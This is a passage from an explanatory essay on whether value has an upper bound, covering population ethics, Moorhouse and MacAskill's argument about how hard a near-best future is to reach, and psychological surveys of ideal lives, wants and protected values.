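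Suppose this number is *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the population in billions. Ten billion people at level 100 then have a value of 100 × 10/20 = 50, whereas any number of people at level 1 have a value below 1. So the Repugnant Conclusion is false on this view. The lives at level 100 are only weakly superior, since ten million of them have a value of about 0.1, and enough lives at level 1 have more.

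The philosopher James Hudson objected that such views can count adding happy people as a loss, for example when everyone is at level 100 and we add an equal number of people at level 50 without affecting anyone else.

| Original population | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| 90 billion | 90 | 71.1 |

The newcomers improve the small world but make the large one worse, because its population is already close to the limit and they bring down the average. Adding a billion people with bad lives, at level −10, to the large world would even be better than adding the newcomers, since it lowers the value only to 89.

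Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replied that some theories of this kind escape Hudson's objection. For example, we could rank people from best off to worst off and give each person's well-being slightly less weight than that of the person before. An extra happy person then always adds something, and the total still has a ceiling if the weights shrink fast enough. But because the best off get the most weight, moving well-being from the worst off to the best off would count as an improvement.

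### One galaxy out of 20 billion

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought ask how close a good future would come to the best one humanity could achieve. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would expect such a future to be nearly as good as possible.

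Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by gambles, as we measured Ann's evening. They give extinction a value of 0 and a *best feasible future*, one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future *mostly great* if its value is above 0.5.

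The answer affects which problems matter most. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if it does, the future will have a tenth of the value it could have. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If the common-sense utopia had a value close to 1, and we were likely to reach something like it, improving the futures in which we survive would add much less.

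On a *linear* view, twice the resources, put to equally good use, produce twice the value. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. On a *sublinear* view, value grows more slowly than resources, with or without a ceiling. The table compares a linear view with two sublinear ones, the logarithm and the bounded function from earlier sections, where *x* is the number of galaxies.

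| Galaxies used ideally | Linear | log(1 + *x*) | *x*/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005% | 2.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 20 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a linear view, a society also has to use its resources in the right way. If some uses produce far more value than others, a happy civilisation that fills every galaxy could still miss most of what it could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely. They mention a survey in which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They suggest that the best use of resources might be a whole planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The survey is weak evidence about the best uses of resources, but on a linear view even a modest difference in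 efficiency causes a large total loss, because the loss occurs in every galaxy.

The linear view also favours long shots. On this view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9, with extinction otherwise, is worth 0.000009. That is 180,000 times as much as an ideal society filling the Milky Way, and the common-sense utopia is worth even less because it occupies only our solar system. Most people would choose the utopia over the gamble. MacAskill points out that someone could rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take it, but even ranking it higher seems mistaken.

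A ceiling on value is attractive because it avoids this ranking. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the gamble is much worse. Refusing long shots has the problems that Beckstead and Thomas describe, but Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that most views with a ceiling still make a mostly great future hard to reach.

They set the logarithm aside because it also favours long shots, and because it makes the value of one region depend on what happens elsewhere. These are reasons to doubt it, but a society needs far fewer galaxies to achieve half of the possible value on a logarithmic view than on a linear one. In the table's example, it needs only about 141,000 of the 20 billion.

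### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling would most naturally apply to the value of the whole universe. But the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can affect only a tiny part of its value. If value approaches the ceiling along a smooth curve, that curve is almost a straight line over the small range humanity can affect.

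Let one unit be a billion galaxies used ideally, so that humanity can add up to 20 units, and let the value of the universe be *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the total number of units in it. If the rest of the universe is empty, humanity's first 10 units add about 95 per cent of the value that all 20 would. If other civilisations already supply 999,999 units, the first 10 add 50.0005 per cent. Using half of the galaxies then achieves almost exactly half of the value humanity could add, as on a linear view, and the common-sense utopia is again worth almost nothing by comparison. The upper bound on value still rules out St. Petersburg games, but it no longer supports the judgement about the common-sense utopia that made it attractive.

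Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect, Hurka's and Ng's views agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average well-being of those people. They argue that this background population is large, since it includes past people and animals and any distant aliens. An increase in population then matters in proportion to its size, as Moorhouse and MacAskill claim, but it is an improvement only if the extra lives are better than the background average.

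Once we count everyone who has ever lived, this convergence can make a view that seemed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply something very close to it. Suppose a million billion creatures have already lived, at an average level of 0.5. By the formula used above, adding ten billion people at level 100 brings the value of the whole world to about 0.5010, while adding 3,000 billion people at level 1 brings it to about 0.5015, so adding the larger group is better.

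The argument about the curve works only if the universe is very large but finite. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, as some cosmological theories allow, then on a bounded view its value is at the ceiling whatever humans do. The view is then not nearly linear, and it gives no reason to prefer one human future to another.

### A ceiling on the difference humans make

Someone who wants the common-sense utopia to count as nearly the best could apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds, so that the number of other civilisations makes no difference. But such views violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. It is hard to see how the dominated option could be better.

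Suppose a distant region of space is equally likely to be empty or home to a civilisation worth 10 units of value. Humans can stay at home and add 5 units, or send everything they have to the region. The expedition would add 16 units if the region is empty and nothing if it is inhabited.

| | Region empty | Region inhabited |
|---|---|---|
| Stay: humans add | 5 | 5 |
| Stay: total value | 5 | 15 |
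| Expedition: humans add | 16 | 0 |
| Expedition: total value | 16 | 10 |

The expedition yields a total value of 10 or 16 and staying yields 5 or 15, so the expedition dominates. But if we value a human contribution of *d* at *d*/(1 + *d*), staying is worth 0.83 and the expedition 0.47. On this view humans should stay home, although the universe has better prospects if they go.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that this happens when people combine caution about risk with a desire to make a difference themselves, and that groups of such people can defeat their own purposes. Suppose two donors can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or gamble on the same coin toss. One donor's gamble does 3 units of good on heads and none on tails, and the other's does 3 on tails and none on heads. With the same function, each donor values the certain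 unit at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.375, so each chooses the certain unit. Together they do 2 units of good, but they would have done 3 for certain if both had gambled.

The post *Better difference-making views* suggests a repair, which is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the expedition example, we compare 10 with 5 and 16 with 15, and the expedition wins both times. But under most of the post's proposals, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available. The repair also gives up the original idea, since we no longer measure what humans add to the universe as they find it.

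### Capping goods and bads separately or together

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to cap the human contribution when a future contains both good and bad things. We can cap the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods and cap what remains.

They compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose *x* units of goods are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), and *x* units of bads are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*).

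| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The future without bads is better on the separate method, and the mixed future is better on the joint method. The rankings differ because the mixed future's single bad subtracts less than 0.01 on the joint method, where it cancels the tenth unit of goods, but 0.5 on the separate method, where it is the first unit on its own curve.

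With separate caps on goods and bads, a tiny proportion of bads can therefore spoil an enormous future. Suppose goods can add at most 1, and the common-sense utopia, around one star, achieves at least 0.5. If bads count as much as goods, one star's worth of bads subtracts at least 0.5. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses all but one of them perfectly, its goods are worth almost 1, but bads around the remaining star subtract at least 0.5, so the future isn't mostly great. The same fraction of the world's current wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

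If a defender raised the ceiling until one star's worth of bads hardly mattered, one star's worth of goods would hardly matter either, and the common-sense utopia would again fall far short of the best feasible future.

With a joint cap, a few bads do little harm, so Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that a mostly great future could be easy to reach. They object that a tiny change can determine whether a future counts as mostly great. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness. The net amount is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great.

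Only part of the strangeness here comes from the ceiling. A linear view that subtracts bads from goods also implies that the million galaxies of misery and happiness are together no better or worse than nothing, which is already hard to believe. With the ceiling, one star is also worth half of everything humanity could achieve, even in a future with so much misery.

A reader of the essay suggested avoiding the problem by multiplying average well-being by a capped function of the number of people. A single happy star would barely change either factor. One author replied that this was Ng's view, and agreed that it avoids the tipping. But the view is still nearly linear in practice unless we apply it only to the difference humans make, and it makes the value of one region depend on others.

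The authors also warned that it would probably favour early extinction. This is a risk for any view that caps goods but not bads. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst would cancel a near certainty of the best. Capping bads as well avoids this, but with separate caps, a small pleasure could again outweigh a vast amount of further suffering.

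### Futures without a number

All of these calculations assume that we can rank all possible futures and the gambles between them, and that the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. MacAskill calls the completeness of this ranking "a very substantive assumption" and leaves for later work what follows if the ranking has many gaps.

Suppose one civilisation devotes itself to music and another to mathematics, and neither is better than the other. To give the musical civilisation a value, we need a gamble between extinction and a best feasible future that is exactly as good as the musical civilisation, and there may not be one. Perhaps the gamble is worse than the musical civilisation if its chance of success is below 20 per cent, better if the chance is above 70 per cent, and incomparable in between. There is then no answer to whether the musical civilisation is mostly great.

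If many kinds of civilisation are incomparable, there may be many futures with no better alternative, and so more ways to reach one. This weakens the claim that a civilisation must put its resources to one very specific use. It weakens the claim about scale less, because a musical civilisation in two galaxies may still be better than the same civilisation in one.

Defining value through gambles also hides the difference between believing that goodness is limited and being cautious about risk. A cautious person might believe that 20 billion ideal galaxies contain 20 billion times as much good as one, but still prefer one for certain to a 50% chance of getting them all. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, she gives the single galaxy a value above 0.5, so her view is not linear.

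MacAskill does not claim that people should always bring about as much good as possible, whatever the means. Readers have asked whether it is wise to aim at a target humanity will probably miss. One compared society to a ship that could look for better waters nearby instead of sailing for a distant island. Moorhouse answered that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for increasing expected value. He hoped that aiming for the best and improving on the likely future would lead to similar policies, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

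Another reader, commenting on the summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, doubted that the answer would change what anyone does now. The reader thought people should work on controlling advanced AI and on who controls it, and leave the question of the best future until later. The reply was that the question matters, although it is still unclear how much anyone can do about it.

### Averaging over moral views

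Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling might average across different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a person who gives equal credence to three views.

| Future | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

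The average value of the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. On this average, the utopia is slightly better than a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

This result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The axioms give each view only an interval scale, so we can multiply all the numbers in the first column by a million without changing the ranking of options on that view. After that, the utopia has an average value of about 34 and the best feasible future about 333,000. The utopia is then worth about a ten-thousandth as much as the best future, so a one-in-5,000 chance of the best future would be preferable to it. To average the views, we have to say how much is at stake on one compared with another, and we can't work this out from any of the three alone.

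Moorhouse and MacAskill show that setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view is not neutral. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. A person using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects she already knew. It is absurd that learning of distant galaxies should make her care so much less about what that view implies for a local choice.

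Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible to equalise the spread of values on each view, so that an outcome one standard deviation better than average is better by the same amount on every view. Alternatively, we can match the views in pairs. Suffering seems equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so we can stretch the unbounded scale until the worst future is −10,000 on both. Good futures seem equally good on the two bounded views, so those scales already match.

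Choosing a different method can reverse a decision. Suppose a safe policy has a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future.

| Method | Safe policy | Ambitious policy |
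|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0 and best at 1 on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Views matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

On the first method, the ambitious policy is far worse than extinction, and on the second it is about ten times as good as the safe one. When Moorhouse and MacAskill equalised the variation instead, the safe policy came out slightly ahead. They draw no firm conclusion about which policy is better, but they argue that on the more plausible methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. If so, the unbounded view has the most influence when every option is better than extinction.

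The same problem arises in a dispute about how fragile a good future is. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, three quarters of futures have a value below about 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. A critic replied that if value is this fragile, fixing one factor will usually leave others wrong. The critic concluded that people should focus on the possibility that value is not fragile, because success would then bring far more of it.

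One author answered that this might hold for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that it also depends on why success would be easy. If it would be easy because future people will work out what is best and pursue it, then more is at stake in that case, as the critic said. If it would be easy only because value has a low upper limit, the critic is comparing two moral views, and scoring both from 0 to 100 per cent assumes that the same amount is at stake under each.

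## How much people say they want: surveys of ideal lives

Arguments for a ceiling on value often start from what most people would accept as good enough, such as the common-sense utopia. Psychologists have tested the related assumption that people want as much as possible of every good thing in their own lives when nothing prevents them from having it.

### Ideal levels of happiness, health and years

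*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reported what 2,392 people in nine places, including the United States, China, India and Peru, would choose for an ideal life. For each of five goods, people picked a number from 0 to 100.

| Good | Meaning of 100 |
|---|---|
| Health | Completely healthy |
| Freedom | Absolute freedom |
| Happiness | Only happiness, no sadness ever |
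| Pleasure | Continuous pleasure |
| Self-esteem | 100% unshakeable self-esteem |

Participants also wrote down an ideal IQ and an ideal lifespan. They gave one lifespan assuming they would age normally, and another assuming a magic pill would keep them young. They could answer "forever" to either question.

Most people did not ask for the maximum. On average, people placed their ideals about 70 to 80 per cent of the way up the scale. More than a third chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that prevented ageing, although 29.3 per cent of people chose to live for ever if they could take the pill.

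The wording probably explains part of the gap between health and happiness. A person can have complete health without giving up anything she cares about, but a life with no sadness would mean not grieving when a friend died. Someone who chose 90 for happiness may have wanted to keep the ability to grieve. Hornsey and colleagues also told people to think carefully and try not to give an automatic answer, which may have discouraged some of them from writing 100.

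The averages are also hard to interpret. An average of 75 could mean that everyone chose 75, or that half chose 50 and half chose 100. Nobody has shown that these numbers form a ratio scale, so a happiness of 80 may not be four fifths of the greatest possible happiness. Hornsey and colleagues describe the ideal IQ as about 30 per cent above average, but IQ has no true zero, so it is unclear what 30 per cent more intelligence would be. People also saw a diagram that labelled 130 "above average intelligence" and 160 "exceptionally gifted", and some may have picked the label they liked and given its number.

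### What a preferred amount implies

Lifespan avoids these problems, because years have a true zero and people could name any number. But the answers still do not show whether value has a ceiling. Suppose Rosa chooses 120 years with the pill and Omar chooses to live for ever. Both could think the value of a life is limited. Omar might value *x* years at *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1. Each further year adds something, so he chooses to live for ever, although all the years after his ninety-ninth together add at most 0.01.

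Rosa's answer implies a limit only on what extra years would add to her life as she imagines it. Perhaps she pictures outliving her children, and would want more years if they could live longer too. She might also think that the value of a whole population's lives has no limit.

Rosa may also be maximising. She can want a limited amount of each good because that makes the best life overall, just as Aristotle's household acquires only as much wealth as it can use. Hornsey and colleagues mention the idea, found in the Chinese principle of yin and yang, that good experiences may depend on bad ones. Someone who believes this will choose some sadness to make her life better.

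Respondents may also have given lower answers because they found much longer lives hard to imagine. The median of 90 years was only slightly above life expectancy in the countries surveyed, and even with the pill, the median was only about 40 years above life expectancy. Few people have known anyone who lived past 100, and nobody has known a healthy 200-year-old. If Rosa reached 119 in perfect health, she might want another decade.

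### Differences between cultures

Hornsey and colleagues predicted that people would have more moderate ideals in *holistic* cultures, their term for those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions hold that opposites belong together, that everything changes and that a person is part of a larger whole. A second study asked the same questions in 27 nations, with a final sample of 5,650 people (the paper's abstract gives 6,239).

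| | Study 1, holistic | Study 1, other | Study 2, holistic | Study 2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the five goods | 74 | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Average ideal IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan, normal ageing | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan with the pill | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

The prediction held in both studies, although the differences were small except for lifespan with the pill. People in both groups usually chose less than the maximum.

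People in some countries tend to avoid the ends of any rating scale, which could produce the same pattern. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the difference also appears when people write in their own answers. The difference largely disappears when people choose ideals for their society, such as how much friendliness or crime it should have. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals in the second study.

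Habits in using rating scales probably do not explain all the differences between nations, but they may explain some. South Koreans had the lowest average of any nation for the five goods, at 64, yet their average ideal IQ of 132 was the third highest. If they wanted less of everything, we would expect a lower ideal IQ too.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar survey of about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Participants read statements about being satisfied with life and rated how well each would describe an "ideal or perfect person", so the maximum did not mean a life free of sadness. About 15 per cent gave the highest possible ideal. About a quarter were below the maximum themselves but did not want to be happier.

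This question is ambiguous in a different way, because a perfect person might always be trying to improve and so never be fully satisfied. Respondents could therefore give this ideal person a moderate score and still want as much happiness as possible for themselves.

Krys and colleagues combined their data with an older survey and found that ideals were higher in "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. But in the second study by Hornsey and colleagues, the four highest averages for the five goods came from Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia. The two surveys asked about different things, so both results may be right. They suggest that people who want the maximum of one good don't necessarily want the maximum of another. Indonesians had high ideals for the five goods, but their median ideal lifespan with the pill was only 100 years.

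Krys and colleagues also found that countries with happier people had higher ideals. The correlation was 0.83 in their own data and 0.68 in the older survey, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Perhaps people adjust their ideals to the lives they know, or perhaps people in some countries rate both their actual and ideal lives highly because they think happiness is important. If people do adjust their ideals, a survey taken after everyone's life had improved would find higher ideals.

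### A lottery with eight prizes

People might want unlimited money even if they want only a limited amount of happiness. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and how much money they would want in it. People then chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the previous one.

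In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent chose $100 billion, which Bain and Bongiorno treat as a sign of unlimited wants. People who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power and success. They were no more common in rich countries than in poor ones.

*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that many people chose a prize of $1 million or $10 million and few chose $1 billion, but more chose $100 billion. This suggests that some people had a house or an early retirement in mind and chose a prize that would pay for it, while others took the most they could get.

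The question was about the person's own ideal life, so the answers may not show how much money people would want for other purposes. A utilitarian might need only $1 million to live as she would like but want $100 billion to spend on malaria treatment. Reynolds reports that people who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems, although most of them would have spent it on themselves.

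Money is also only a means, so Aristotle would expect people to want a limited amount of it. That limit doesn't show that there is a limit to how good their lives could be. Someone may turn down $100 billion because she would lose her privacy and never know who her real friends were.

### Whether wants grow with income

Some economists replied that earlier research had shown that wants are insatiable. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, they cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American surveys from 1975 to 1991. These surveys listed ten goods, including a holiday home, a second car and travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they acquired more of the goods but still wanted about two more than they had.

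If this is right, the lottery answers do not show that wants are limited in the long run. Suppose a woman has three of the goods and wants five. After a pay rise she has five and wants seven. Her wants are limited at any given time, but no income will ever satisfy them. She could sincerely choose $10 million in the survey, win it, and then want $100 million. This resembles Hobbes's view of happiness as a progress from one object of desire to the next.

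Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same surveys. They say the earlier work used selected parts of the data, whereas they analysed responses from all 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and those with higher incomes had fewer on average.

The list makes this result hard to interpret. Someone who already has nine of the ten goods can want only one more from the list, even if she also wants a yacht. So rich people may appear to have fewer unfulfilled wants only because the list is too short. Bain accepts that ten goods cannot cover everything, and points to more general questions in the same surveys. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. These answers are better evidence, but a person can say she doesn't want "a lot" of money and still want more than she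 has.

Comparing rich people with poor people also doesn't show how a person's wants change as they get richer. In both studies by Hornsey and colleagues, people who thought their household income was above average chose slightly higher ideals for themselves. This is consistent with Easterlin's view that people want more as they get richer, but it doesn't show that their wants keep growing for ever.

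Bain also quotes a journal editor who rejected the new analysis because hardly any economists believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain infers that textbooks are teaching students something economists do not believe. But economists do not need insatiable wants to explain why resources are scarce, because even people with limited wants can want far more than there is. If each of the world's eight billion people had $10 million, they would have $80,000 trillion between them, 200 times MacAskill's figure for the world's current wealth.

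### Values that people refuse to trade

The surveys so far measure how much of a good people want. Other psychologists have asked whether people would give up one good for another. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) give that name to values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. For example, someone may say that no economic benefit could justify cutting down an ancient forest.

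Baron and Spranca propose that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, although these values look like the view that one good is superior to any amount of another, as Haydn's life may be to the oyster's. Baron and Leshner (2000) describe some of the evidence in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* People who hold such a value about forests tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They would refuse to buy shares in a company that fells forests even if refusing saved no trees. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several.

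A person who simply thought that forests were worth more than any amount of money would want to save as many as possible. These answers fit better with honouring forests than with promoting them. So a person can refuse to trade a forest for money without thinking that forests have infinite value.

To test how firmly people hold these values, Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an ancient forest or buying clothes made by young children. In 57 per cent of their answers, the students said the action was unacceptable however great the benefits. When the researchers asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each of these actions, the students could think of one for about half of them, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

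In another experiment, people answered eight questions about protected values, tried to think of exceptions for four of them, and then answered all eight again. Refusals fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the four they had reconsidered, and barely changed on the other four, which served as a comparison (46 to 47 per cent). Most refusals therefore remained, and some of the people who changed their answers may have been trying to please the researchers, who had just told them that they might be able to think of exceptions.

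People set aside their objections more often when the harm was unlikely. In one experiment, 49 people considered a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, make a wild plant extinct. In some answers, people said that the wheat was unacceptable if it did any harm, or even if it did none. In 43 per cent of these cases, they still approved the wheat when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. The figure was about 8 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten.

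Someone who ranked wild plants lexically above any benefit from wheat would refuse even the smallest risk to the plants. Many of these people accepted small risks, so they do not have a lexical ranking. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that respondents may have treated a one in ten million chance as zero. People can also accept small risks while following a rule against certain actions. For example, a woman who would never run someone over for money still drives to work, although she might kill a pedestrian on the way.

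Protected values can also conflict with each other. When Baron and Leshner asked people to choose between cuts to two government programmes they had wanted to protect, people said in only 7 per cent of cases that either cut would be wrong. But in 23 per cent of cases, they said that such choices could always be avoided. People who believe this can refuse every trade-off without asking which value matters more.

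Protected values also appear to be stable. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental problems and described the same outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The description affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not of people with strong ones. These values also more often involved a duty to act than a prohibition, so Baron and Spranca's rules have to include duties to protect a forest, for example, as well as prohibitions on destroying one.

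### Johnny and the million dollars

Some trade-offs make people angry even when someone else considers them. People are offended when asked what their children or acts of friendship are worth in money, as Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs*. For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and about buying and selling such things as votes, body organs and the right to adopt a child. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the others. The twelve libertarians in the analysis were hardly bothered by either, so what people regard as beyond price depends partly on their politics.

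In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who can save a five-year-old boy called Johnny by paying for a liver transplant. The operation costs $1 million, which the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In another version, Robert has only one liver and must choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Some people read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time. The table gives their average outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

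| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, not the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Saves the money, not Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves Johnny, not the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Saves the other boy, not Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for hesitating when the choice was between a child and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with the slogan "To compare is to destroy". On this view, someone who seriously considers what a child is worth in money has already failed to value the child properly. This is close to what Anderson says about love and use.

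The experiment shows that people judge Robert by how he thinks as well as by what he does. A maximiser can explain this as Bailey explains why people are insulted when offered money to spend a month away from their spouse. Patients have good reason to want a director who doesn't hesitate over money when a child is dying, because one who hesitates may decide against them next time. So the outrage is evidence about what people want from a director, and a utilitarian may want the same thing.

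Attitudes to taboo trade-offs can also change. In surveys by Tetlock, summarised on the economics website Econlib, 90 per cent of people opposed markets in organs and adoption. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off if someone presents it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

If the story about Johnny were retold so that the $1 million would buy equipment that saves ten other children, Robert would be choosing between one child and ten. Someone who was outraged by the original story might now accept his decision to let Johnny die. But she would be comparing lives with lives, so her change of mind would not show that she had put a price on Johnny's life.
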